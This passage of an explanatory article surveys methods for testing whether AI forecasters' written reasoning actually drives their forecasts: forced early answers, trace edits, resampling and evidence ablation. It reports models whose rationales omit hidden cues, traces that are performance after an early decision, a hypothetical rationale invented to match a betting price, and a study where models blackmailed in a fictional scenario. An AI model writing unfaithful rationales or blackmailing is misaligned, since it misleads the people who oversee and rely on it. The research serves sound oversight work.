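log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where q is the question, a the final answer and r₁ to rₙ the steps. Here p is the model's probability of giving the answer a. If that is 0.9 after the full trace and 0.45 after the shortened one, the effect is ln 2, or 0.69. In a yes/no forecast the answer is itself a probability, so the natural counterpart is the difference between the two forecasts in log-odds.

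*Drop the Act* (2026) defines a commitment point as the first step at which the model, if forced to answer, would answer correctly, and treats all later reasoning as performance. This definition can't be applied before the event because the correct answer isn't known yet. Using the first forced answer that matches the final forecast would be unreliable, since a forecast can reach that value by chance and then move away. For forecasts, a workable commitment point is the earliest step from which every forced answer stays within the noise floor of the final number.

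### Two curves for the merger question

Suppose two forecasters receive the merger question with both articles in the prompt and write the same trace. The first half covers the base rate and the deal's terms, the next quarter covers the regulator's clearance, and the last quarter covers the lawsuit. Both end at 27%, but they give different answers when forced to answer before finishing the trace.

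| Share of trace kept | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 20% |
| 25% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 75% | 27% | 43% |
| 100% | 27% | 27% |

A's curve is flat to within the noise of about one percentage point. A would have answered 27% without any written reasoning, so its paragraph on the lawsuit didn't lower the forecast. The lawsuit may still have mattered, because the curve would be flat whether the trace is a by-product that reports both articles correctly or A copied a betting price.

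B did not use the articles until its trace discussed them, although they were in the prompt all along. Its forecast then rose by about 1.1 in log-odds and fell by about 0.7, as the likelihood-ratio calculation requires. This is good evidence that the number depended on the second half of the trace, but not that it depended on the argument there. If the third quarter contains the words "this brings us to 43%", the forced answer may simply repeat that figure, and the test would not show where it came from. Experimenters should therefore note where a trace first states a number. Sarfati and colleagues had to deal with early answers of this kind in GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model they studied for comparison, whose traces often contained an answer well before the official one.

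A rationale can be incomplete even when the model's confidence in its answer shifts late in the reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed this using multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school reasoning and science. The researchers planted misleading cues in the prompts, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. In two small models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, confidence in the suggested answer often rose during traces that never mentioned the cue. The written steps helped the models reach that answer but omitted the cue's influence.

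They also found the reverse in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Confidence in the suggested answer was usually high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace credited the cue. Those traces accurately reported the cue's influence, but the cue had already had its effect before the reasoning began.

The usual shape of the curve also depends on training. The imitation-trained models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary chat models. Qwen3-32B mostly produced flat curves, and Eternis made its 8B forecaster from a smaller model in the same family. A flat curve from an Eternis model is therefore roughly what one would expect, even without considering anything specific to forecasting.

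### The experiment on Eternis-Forecaster 32B

Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model built for forecasting, on each question ten times with an empty reasoning block and ten times with free reasoning. They did not test partial reasoning. The questions came from the OpenForesight test set and from two sets based on Al Jazeera reporting, which differ in theme and format from the training data. The prompts in the early-2026 set contain no retrieved articles.

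| | OpenForesight test (302 questions) | Al Jazeera, late 2025 (491) | Al Jazeera, early 2026 (330) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of forced and free confidence, averaged per question | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Forced answer matches the most common free answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |

Reasoning improved accuracy on the test set by 1.9 percentage points, and by less on the other two. Average confidence did not shift systematically.

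The probabilities the model assigned to different answers in a single forced pass, before choosing one, almost matched the distribution from sampling many forced answers (r = 0.982). They also included plausible candidates that never appeared in 50 sampled runs. So the model usually starts with several candidates, some much stronger than others. Letting it reason first increased the probability of the leading candidate on 67% of questions (the same figure as the match rate, by coincidence).

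When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer only 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The remaining 24% must have ended in a different wrong answer. The right answer usually wasn't among the forced candidates, which suggests that missing information was a bigger problem than too little reasoning.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the trace mostly confirms and sharpens a forecast the model has already made from the prompt. They use this to save money by having the system answer at once when the forced candidates are concentrated on one answer, and reason only when they are not. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. An operator using this scheme would have no trace for many forecasts, so any rationale published with them would have to be written afterwards.

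### What the agreement shows

The 67% match rate should be compared with how often free runs match the most common answer, because a model's answers can vary even with full reasoning. The rate alone doesn't show that the model decides two-thirds of its forecasts in advance. Suppose that free runs on who will become Ukraine's prime minister name Svyrydenko 60% of the time, a second candidate 30% and a third 10%. A new run with full reasoning would match the most common answer only 60% of the time. If forced answers matched it just as often, removing the reasoning would have made no more difference than running the model again. If free runs matched it 95% of the time, a forced match rate of 67% would mean that reasoning changed a great deal.

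The experiment therefore needs a baseline for how often free runs agree with each other, which Sarfati and colleagues report only for the 8B model. For that model, the average share of runs giving the most common answer fell from 65.9% to 30.1% as they raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If the 32B model's answers vary as much, a 67% match is at least as good as another free run would achieve, and the case for early commitment is stronger than the 67% alone suggests. However, the most common of ten forced answers varies less than a single one, so it should be compared with the most common of ten new free answers.

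A model can also give the same answer with and without reasoning for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues had used the rate of such matches as a measure of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated this with three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, and found that weak models' answers often matched because the models favoured a particular answer letter. After Bentham and colleagues divided the match rate by how often a model chose the same letter when they shuffled the options, the weak models' scores dropped sharply. But the corrected scores followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), presumably because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning will give the same answer with it. OpenForesight-style forecasting questions have no answer letters, but a model could similarly favour the incumbent,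 or whoever appears most often in the articles.

The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any procedure will produce high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hopeless ones. Suppose average confidence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and reasoning then shifts each question's confidence up or down at random, typically by 12 points. The correlation between forced and free confidence would still be 25/√(25² + 12²), or 0.90, yet a 12-point shift would matter to someone deciding whether to hedge a merger. The two confidence values may also refer to different answers. If the model names Svyrydenko with 0.6 when forced and a rival with 0.6 after reasoning, the correlation treats this as perfect agreement.

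A better check compares runs of the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The experimenter cuts ten free traces halfway, forces the model to state its confidence at each cut, and checks whether the traces with above-average confidence there also finish above average. If they do, the first half of the trace contains or reflects something that influences the final confidence. Otherwise, either the second half matters or the differences are noise.

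Stated confidence may also be the wrong measure to plot. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied small models that took shortcuts in maths and coding problems. When the prompt gave away the answer, they counted a trace as a shortcut if the model got the problem right with the hint and wrong without it. Shortcut traces tended to show high confidence early, but how well this distinguished them from genuine reasoning depended on how confidence was measured. When the measure was how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were, a randomly chosen shortcut trace scored higher than a genuine one 78% of the time in maths and 64% in coding, where 50% is chance. When it was the model's stated numerical confidence, the figures were 76% and 33%. By this standard, the candidate distributions that Sarfati and colleagues extracted are more informative than the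 correlation between stated confidences.

Even if better baselines confirmed that the 32B model settles most forecasts before it reasons, its rationales could still accurately cite the article that decided the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful, though they think it can be unfaithful in more ways.

### Is forecasting more like recall or like hard science?

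Early commitment is common in some tasks and rare in others. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task in *Reasoning Theater*, which shares two authors with the Eternis study. They forced answers at points throughout the reasoning traces of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They also used another model, a monitor, to identify which answer, if any, each partial trace pointed to. If forced answers predict the final choice long before the monitor can, the model's answer is settled before its text reveals it.

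On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which forced answers and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so the two question sets differed much less.

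In one of their cases, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although a classifier reading its internal state put its confidence in the final answer above 90% from the first step. In another case, it was asked what a line of code would print. It favoured the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when it identified the question as being about Python 3 and its text and internal state changed together.

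The OpenForesight questions are more like recall, because the 8B model does best when an article in the prompt mentions the answer. Finding a name in a news story takes little reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the trace adds little. The merger question is closer to the science problems, because the model has to choose a base rate, judge two pieces of evidence and combine them. Conditional questions and long-range estimates, such as the one about halving colds by 2040, probably require even more reasoning.

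Many forecasts fit neither pattern. A hard science question contains enough information to reach the answer, so confidence can climb as the model works, but a question about next month's events may not contain enough. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the test questions by how widely the forced candidates were spread. In the third with the widest spread, the model was right only 13% of the time even after reasoning, and the right answer was seldom in the prompt. On such questions, a forecast can stay flat because the model has nothing to work out, and a trace that goes back and forth before ending at low confidence isn't performative. It would be useful to report forced-answer results separately for questions whose articles contain the answer, questions that need calculation, and questions that the available evidence can't settle.

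Results from Eternis are also hard to transfer to systems that search while they reason. Each agent in Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster searches for news during its reasoning, so emptying its trace would remove the evidence too. An experimenter can delete only the model's own words and keep the search results, but those words determined what the agent searched for. The trace can therefore shape the forecast even if the model doesn't use it when choosing the number. The Eternis prompts come with their articles already selected, so the reasoning can't affect which articles the model sees.

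Larger models may settle on an answer earlier. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could predict final answers to the recall questions much earlier in the trace for the largest model than for the smaller ones. They also found that smaller models answer poorly when interrupted. Forced answers from the 14B and 32B versions became less accurate in the second half of the trace, which is hard to explain if a forced answer shows the model's current answer. Part of a late change in forced answers may therefore come from the forcing. One precaution is to force an answer after the complete trace as well. If that answer doesn't match the run's own forecast, the earlier points on the curve are suspect.

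A model may have an early answer without an argument to support it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found signs of the final answer in a model's internal state near the start of its reasoning, but these were coarse and less predictive than asking the model to answer directly. The paper interprets them as a vague impression rather than a plan. On this view, a forecasting model might lean toward 27% early on and still form its reasons as it writes.

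### When reasoning only defends the first guess

A forecast can change at every step of a trace and still move in a direction that was likely from the start. For example, a model that starts at 70% might find another argument in favour at each step and finish at 85%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this pattern.

Rational forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to rise. Suppose a forecaster gives the merger a 20% chance of closing on time and is about to learn whether the regulator has cleared it. Among mergers that close on time, 60% have clearance by this stage, compared with 20% of the others. The chance of learning that this one has clearance is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. Learning that it does would raise the forecast to 43%, and learning that it doesn't would lower the forecast to 11%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two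 forecasts average 20%, the original forecast. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. The expected-evidence check in the previous section applies the same rule to separate questions.

To test for it, one takes many questions and fits a line,

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error,

where b is the belief before a stretch of reasoning and Δb the change during it. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the starting belief says nothing about the direction of change, the score is zero. If high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, it is positive, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.04, a question that starts 50 points above another should gain 2 points on it.

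He and colleagues applied the test to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, along with online debates and academic peer review. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned step by step with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for their existing view. Because the researchers distrusted the models' own confidence figures, they had GPT-4o read the traces as an outside judge and assign a probability after each step. Its probabilities correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, who rated about 20 problems each.

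For step-by-step reasoning on forecasting questions, all 18 combinations of model and instruction had positive scores, 15 of them statistically significant. The average was 0.037 per step. If this effect compounds, a forecast that starts 20 points above the level where no change is expected will be about 29 points above it after ten steps. With no special instruction, scores ranged from 0.002 for GPT-4o to 0.076 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero. Entrenchment was stronger in the other two domains, where judgement and values matter more.

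Higher entrenchment scores were associated with worse forecasts. In the fitted relationship, an entrenchment score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, which is the score for always forecasting 50%, and an entrenchment score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly above 0.25. These models therefore had almost no forecasting skill in this set-up, and current systems are far better. DeepSeek R1, which learned to produce long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, so the problem may have shrunk since.

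A positive score can also occur because good reasoning corrects initial forecasts that are too close to 50%. The martingale property guarantees a slope of zero only if the initial beliefs are calibrated, and the AIA Forecaster's developers found that language models often hedge towards 50%. If events that a model initially puts at 70% happen 85% of the time, good reasoning should raise those forecasts, which will make the score positive. The link with worse Brier scores suggests that this isn't the main explanation for these results, but it could be for a better forecaster. Random errors in the judge's first reading make the slope more negative, which can hide entrenchment, because if the judge reads the initial belief too high by chance, its next reading will tend to be lower.

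The score also has more basic limits as a test of faithfulness. A model that never updates has a Δb of zero on every question, so its score is exactly zero even if it copied every forecast from a betting market. A biased reasoner can also describe its bias accurately. For example, a trace might say that the lawsuit is probably minor because the deal already looked likely to close. This poor reasoning would raise the score, but it may be how the model arrived at its number. The models instructed to argue for their existing view were biased in this way, and anyone reading their traces could see that the arguments all favored one side.

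The judge's probabilities also come entirely from the text, so they can't show whether the model would have given a different forecast at that point. To test this, an experimenter could force an answer at each of the same steps and fit the same line to both sets of probabilities. If the judge's probabilities rise from 50% to 85% while the forced ones stay at 85% throughout, the trace shows a gradual change in the forecast that never took place.

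## Rewriting the reasoning

Rewriting a trace changes its content but keeps its length roughly constant, which avoids the loss of computation that comes with cutting the trace short. The experimenter holds the question and the articles fixed, changes part of the trace, lets the model finish, and compares the new forecast with the old one. If the forecast depends on the reasoning, it should change when the reasoning does, and sometimes the experimenter can calculate by how much.

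### Where to make the edit

The edit must come before the final number, because a model writes from left to right and nothing after the stated probability can affect it. Leaving intermediate figures unchanged can also hide the edit's effect. Suppose the merger trace starts from "one in five such deals closes on time", reaches 43% after the clearance, and ends at 27% after the lawsuit. If the experimenter changes "one in five" to "one in two" but leaves the 43% in place, the model can continue from 43% and end at 27% again, which would make it look as if the base rate didn't matter.

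After editing a step in a model's reasoning, researchers usually delete everything that follows and let the model write the rest. The change can then affect the later steps, but the model may also drop or correct it. Researchers can instead update every later figure by hand and force an answer at the end, but then the model may just repeat the last figure in the trace.

Either way, the experiment needs controls. One is to cut the original trace at the same place and let the model continue, which shows how much the result varies without an edit. Another is to make a neutral edit. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers appended one sentence to each of 240 partly written traces from agents choosing moves on a grid. A sentence that named no move still changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A sentence asserting, without argument,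 that the preferred move was correct raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. This is a reason, when testing a forecaster, to edit premises such as the base rate rather than conclusions such as "the deal will probably close".

### From paraphrase to a changed figure

The mildest edit is a paraphrase. The meaning stays the same, so any change in the forecast should be within the noise floor. If the change is larger, the wording may also cause part of any change seen after a stronger edit.

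It is hard to paraphrase a reasoning trace without changing its effect on the model. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models at five points, using problems that all the models had solved, and sampled eight continuations of each edited trace. Paraphrase lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including deliberate errors. It had removed many expressions of doubt, which appeared in about 15% of sentences in ordinary traces but 7% in the paraphrased text, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Seven models wrote traces that were 22 to 62% shorter, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. The paraphrase replaced the whole trace up to the chosen point, whereas the other edits changed only the last step, which may explain some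 of the difference in their effects. Removing doubt from a forecast's rationale changes the evidence for its probability, as when a paraphrase turns "this could easily slip past March" into "the timetable is tight".

A much stronger edit replaces the trace with one from another question. If the forecaster still answers 27% to a merger question when given a trace about the next prime minister of Ukraine, its number comes from the prompt. But any competent model can detect that this trace is off topic, so a trace about a different merger is a better test.

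The donor trace can come from the same question under a different prompt. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted progressively longer pieces of it into a prompt that contained no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the trace, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack. A betting price could shape a merger forecast in the same way, by biasing each step of a trace that never mentions it.

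Reversing a key claim is more selective. It is better to reverse an inference than a fact from the article in the prompt. Replacing "the regulator has cleared the deal" with "the regulator has blocked the deal" contradicts the article, so a model can sensibly ignore the new sentence. The experimenter could instead replace "the clearance raises the probability considerably" with "the clearance means little, because nearly every deal gets one by this stage". If the model uses the new sentence, the clearance's likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1 and the forecast should fall to 11%.

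The replacement should also resemble the original in form. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) accepts an altered step only if its length is within two tokens of the original's. The altered text may also be at most 1.5 times as surprising to the model under test as the original for school mathematics, and at most 3.5 times for two other tasks.

Changing a stated quantity easily satisfies both conditions and gives the most precise prediction. Suppose the experimenter changes the merger's base rate from 20% to 50% and deletes the rest of the trace. The starting odds rise from 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 3 for the clearance and 0.5 for the lawsuit gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The expected shift in log-odds is ln 4, or about 1.39.

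If the forecast rises only to 35%, its log-odds go from −0.98 to −0.62, a shift of 0.36, or about a quarter of the expected amount. If single runs typically vary by 3 percentage points, this fraction has a typical error of about 0.15 with one run before the edit and one after, and about 0.05 with ten of each. Ten runs of each are therefore enough to show clearly that the forecast moved, but by less than the new base rate implies.

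An average of about 35% can still come from two different patterns. Every run might end near 35%, which would suggest that the model gives the written base rate some weight and relies on something else for the rest. Or a quarter of the runs might go to 60% while the others return to 27%, in which case the model follows its text completely when it accepts the edit. To tell these patterns apart, the experimenter has to look at the separate runs and at what the model wrote in them.

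### Models that repair the edit

Reasoning models often detect errors in their own traces. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a false statement about multiplying by nine into one model's trace, the model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the problem. Another time it stopped at an inserted step that was correct, checked it and accepted it. Across models, expressions of doubt became more frequent after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The models usually still reached the right answer, though larger models recovered more reliably and early edits did more damage.

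An unchanged number is therefore ambiguous. The model may have ignored the edited sentence, or it may have rejected it and gone back to its original figure. Open rejection is evidence that the model uses its text, because it had to process the sentence to reject it. It is more worrying when the model accepts a 50% base rate in its trace and still forecasts 27%. An experimenter should count these runs separately from those that follow the edit and those that openly correct it.

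Repair may be less common in forecasting, which, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out, has no single correct reasoning path. A model can check a multiplication by redoing it, but it can check how many comparable mergers close on time only if an article gives the figure or it remembers one. Models should therefore repair edited base rates less often than edited arithmetic, though this is a conjecture until someone tests it on a forecaster.

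### Resampling instead of rewriting

Another approach lets the model supply the replacement. The experimenter keeps the trace up to a chosen sentence, deletes that sentence and everything after it, and samples new continuations. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for each sentence in 20 traces, with 100 continuations each time. The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard mathematics problems. They defined a sentence's importance as

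D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ].

Here S is the original sentence, T is the sentence the model wrote in its place, and T ≉ S means the two differ in meaning. A and A′ are the final answers with the original and with the replacement, and D_KL measures how far apart their distributions are. A sentence that makes no difference to the final answers has an importance of zero.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that turned back from an earlier step, mattered more than sentences that carried out calculations. Calculations had ranked highest when the model was forced to answer after each sentence. Bogdan and colleagues explain that an earlier plan may already determine the result of a calculation, even though the forced answer changes at the calculation. In the merger trace, the equivalent of the plan would be the sentence where the model chooses which deals count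 as comparable, because the 20% follows once it has chosen all mergers of the past decade.

For a yes/no forecast, a signed measure is more useful than D_KL because it shows which way the forecast moved. Macar and colleagues used one to study how Qwen3-8B, the model from which Eternis made its smaller forecaster, screens job applications. They measured how much the rate of "yes" decisions changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that a candidate's previous role was more senior made "no" more likely. For forecasts, the equivalent would be the change in average log-odds.

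Resampled text also fits its surroundings better than text an experimenter writes, which affects the results. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to deter models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the outcome very little on average. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. So a small change in a forecast after a handwritten edit is poor evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the forecast. The forecaster that moved only to 35% might have moved further if it had generated the 50% base rate itself.

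Deleted ideas also tend to return. If the model drops "one in five such deals closes on time" but writes the same thing two sentences later, the forecast won't change, however much the base rate matters. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea no longer appeared. In the blackmail traces, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader would take them for the motive. Plans had more effect. However, runs in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. For example, the model may never mention a base rate in a merger trace because it found the clearance decisive, and finding it decisive would by itself raise the forecast.

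Thorough resampling takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each sentence would require over 14,000 runs for an average trace. For the job applications, Macar and colleagues instead resampled once per sentence across hundreds of traces and grouped similar sentences. This design is probably more practical for a forecasting system, where the same few kinds of argument recur.

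### Edited traces in numerical forecasting

Direct evidence on forecasts comes from numerical series. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Time-R1, to read past values, reason in writing about trends and cycles, and predict the next values, usually 96. They compared its normal forecasts with those of a separate version trained to answer without reasoning. They also tested the normal model with a trace it had written for another sample in the same dataset. In a third test, they reversed the conclusions in its own trace, so that a rising trend became a falling one, but kept the format and style. The table shows how much the mean squared error rose in each case.

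| Dataset | Trained without reasoning | Another sample's trace | Reversed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Electricity, every 15 minutes | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| Wind, every 15 minutes | 7% | 17% | 22% |

The text of the trace influences Time-R1's forecasts, since a model that didn't use its trace would be equally accurate with any trace. The influence is probably larger than the percentages suggest. If the edits shift forecasts in directions unrelated to the original errors, the squared shift adds to the squared error. A 14% rise in squared error then implies a typical shift of 37% of the original typical error (√0.14 ≈ 0.37), and a 22% rise implies 47%.

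Bad text did more harm than no text, which suggests that the model follows its trace but doesn't show that the trace adds much. A model that could forecast well without a trace could still be misled by a bad one. The column for the version trained without reasoning gives a better idea of what the trace contributes. The error there was only 3 to 7% higher, although this compares two differently trained models. Leaving out reinforcement learning more than doubled the error on all three datasets.

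The study has no paraphrase control, so some of the damage from reversed conclusions may come from the rewriting itself. The swapped traces may instead understate the effect of the reasoning, because two stretches of hourly electricity data have much the same daily cycle and another sample's trace may be largely correct. Time-R1 first learned to reason by imitating explanations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written after seeing the correct values, yet its own traces evidently came to affect its forecasts.

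It is uncertain how far this carries over to news events, and Sarfati and colleagues treat forecasting numerical series and forecasting news events as different problems. In a numerical series, the history in the prompt contains most of what the model needs, and the model uses the trace to settle a few broad choices, such as whether a trend will continue. A merger forecast has no such history, so the base rate and weights chosen in the trace could matter more. Yet Eternis's 32B model mostly reached the same forecasts without a trace. The findings are compatible, because a model can forecast without a trace and still follow one when it is there. For example, it could answer 27% with an empty trace and 60% after reading, in its own trace, that half of such deals close on time.

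### Does supplied reasoning improve forecasts?

If models follow their traces, better reasoning should produce better forecasts. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) examined this on ten datasets of numerical series, including solar power, taxi trips and share prices. When forecasting directly, the model beat a naive method, which repeats the last seasonal cycle, on an average of 40.2% of samples. When the prompt included reasoning, the average rose to 56.6%. For solar power, the share rose from 30.7% to 70.4%.

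However, the researchers had used the true outcomes to select the supplied reasoning. Their system wrote several traces for each sample, turned each into a forecast, scored the forecasts against the outcomes and favoured the most accurate. If the best forecast failed to beat the naive method, the system tried again, for up to three rounds. On solar power, it beat the naive method for 39.1% of samples with one round and 70.4% with three. Ahamed and colleagues read this steady rise as proof that feedback corrects errors, but picking the best of more attempts would also raise the success rate. Three independent attempts with a 39.1% chance each would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.609³, or 77%, of cases. Attempts on the same sample aren't independent, so the rate from chance alone is lower, but selection could still account for much of the gain.

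The system could also look up events from the forecast period. This seems to have mattered little, since giving ordinary models the same knowledge in 100 cases reduced their average error relative to the naive method's only from 1.78 to 1.76. The benchmark shows that a model can turn a well-chosen trace into a better forecast, but the selection problem remains, because choosing traces this way requires outcomes that aren't available when a real forecast is made.

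Models' own reasoning, written without access to the outcome, is a fairer test. When Ahamed and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to reason in writing, its relative error fell from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power but rose from 0.715 to 1.114 on Amazon's share price. They blame the increase on "narrative bias", in which a model invents a causal story and bases its forecast on it. Share prices, like the subjects of many news questions, are easy to invent stories about and have few stable patterns. On such questions, written reasoning may influence the forecast and make it less accurate.

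### Agreement with human labels

These tests treat it as a sign of faithfulness if the number changes when the reasoning is edited. *FaithCoT-Bench* compares that sign with human judgement. Two annotators read more than 1,000 traces by four models on logic, factual, algebra and biology questions. They labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't settle. The researchers then applied several automatic tests to the traces, including some introduced by Lanham and colleagues. If the answer stayed the same after an edit, that counted as a sign of unfaithfulness.

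They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If the annotators and the test each label 30% of traces unfaithful, they will agree on 58% of traces by chance. Agreement on 66% then gives a kappa of only 0.19. The table summarizes the 16 combinations of model and question set.

| Test | Lowest kappa | Median | Highest | Below zero |
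|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mistakes | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1 of 16 |
| Paraphrase | −0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2 of 16 |
| Removed steps | −0.16 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 8 of 16 |
| Early answering | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 7 of 16 |

Random guessing scored between −0.21 and 0.07 on the same data, so many of these results are no better than chance. The "paraphrase" test may also invert or distort a step's meaning, which makes it closer to reversing a claim than to the mild edit described earlier. A true paraphrase should ideally leave the answer unchanged.

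The low agreement doesn't show whether the tests or the labels are wrong. The annotators could judge only whether the text looked as if it had caused the answer, not what actually caused it. The sign of unfaithfulness they found most often was a skipped step, but a trace that skips a step can still determine the answer. A language model asked to judge whole traces agreed better with the annotators, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions. But it looked for the same signs in the same text, so its agreement is little evidence of what caused the answers.

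These tests are limited because an edit is informative only if it changes a step the answer depends on. Most steps in algebra meet that condition, and the test that adds mistakes had its best result there. On biology questions, the same test scored below 0.07 for three of the four models. *FaithCoT-Bench* attributes such failures to reasoning with redundant or loosely connected steps, which is a fair description of most forecasting rationales. If an experimenter corrupts the argument about the lawsuit, the base rate and the clearance can still keep the merger forecast near its old value. Editing each consideration in turn and comparing each change in the forecast with the expected change is therefore safer than judging a trace unfaithful because a single edit had no effect.

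Annotators' labels and edit tests can disagree, as the merger rationale that a model invented to match a betting price shows. Annotators would probably call it faithful because it is coherent and omits nothing obvious. But suppose the base rate, the clearance and the lawsuit were edited while the price stayed in the prompt. If the forecast stayed at 27% and the model wrote no objection to the edits, the results would suggest that the rationale was unfaithful.

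## Changing the evidence and seeing whether the rationale reports it

Rewriting a trace tests whether the number depends on the words, but readers of a forecast usually want to know which sources influenced the number. An experimenter can test this by changing the sources, letting the model write a new trace, and recording what happens to both the number and the text.

Removing a source is called evidence ablation, and adding a made-up one is called evidence injection. Either can end in four ways.

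| | The rationale reports the source | The rationale shows no sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast moves | Faithful about this source | Silent influence |
| The forecast stays put | The source is cited but made no difference | The source is irrelevant, or another one repeats it |

The merger forecaster that copied 27% from a betting market would be unfaithful in both ways. Removing the clearance article would change its rationale but not its forecast, while removing the betting price might change only the forecast.

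### Holding the sources fixed

The comparison works only if every run reads the same sources apart from the one being tested, so the system cannot run a new search each time. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a search agent five times on a single question. Every run began at 50%, but different queries led to different evidence, and the forecasts spread out to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is too much variation to detect the effect of one missing article.

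The remedy is to record what a search returns and have the model forecast from the record. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this for 150 open prediction-market questions in *FORECASTGYM*, a benchmark for forecasting agents. Over two weeks in September, they queried four commercial search services every two days and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, models forecast from the stored results without live search. Searching again at that stage would not have worked because the new results could have revealed the outcomes. When the researchers reran their queries on 60 settled questions, the outcome was nearly explicit in one service's results for 92% of them, even with a filter for earlier dates.

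With the record fixed, an experimenter can separately change the model, the search service, the evidence or the notes the model carries from one date to the next. Changing only the search service moved the Brier score of Gemini 3.8 Flash by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models reading the same evidence differed by 0.027. Without any evidence, every model scored between 0.258 and 0.300, which is worse than always answering 50%. The forecasts clearly depend on the sources as a whole, but tracing them to particular sources is difficult.

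Tao and colleagues were mainly studying accuracy, but they also had each model return a short rationale and a list of the items it relied on. An experimenter could remove the listed items one by one, then an equal number of unlisted ones, and check whether removing the listed items changes the forecast more. The list needs checking because a model may read a fact and give it too little weight. For a question on whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a particular week, all four models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of them still put the chance at 43 to 60%, when the market price was 6%.

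*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also replays dated news, but its agents choose their own searches in an archive of 18.8 million articles. Deleting an article from the archive would test the whole system, including its search, rather than only how the model uses the text it is given, as deleting it from a fixed prompt does. The agent might also find the same fact in another article.

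Comparisons between models need a condition with no evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) switched off search and gave the same stored articles to a trained forecasting agent and to the model it was trained from. The trained agent's Brier score was about 0.06 better with the articles and 0.035 better when both saw only the question, so more than half of its advantage did not come from the articles.

### How large a change counts

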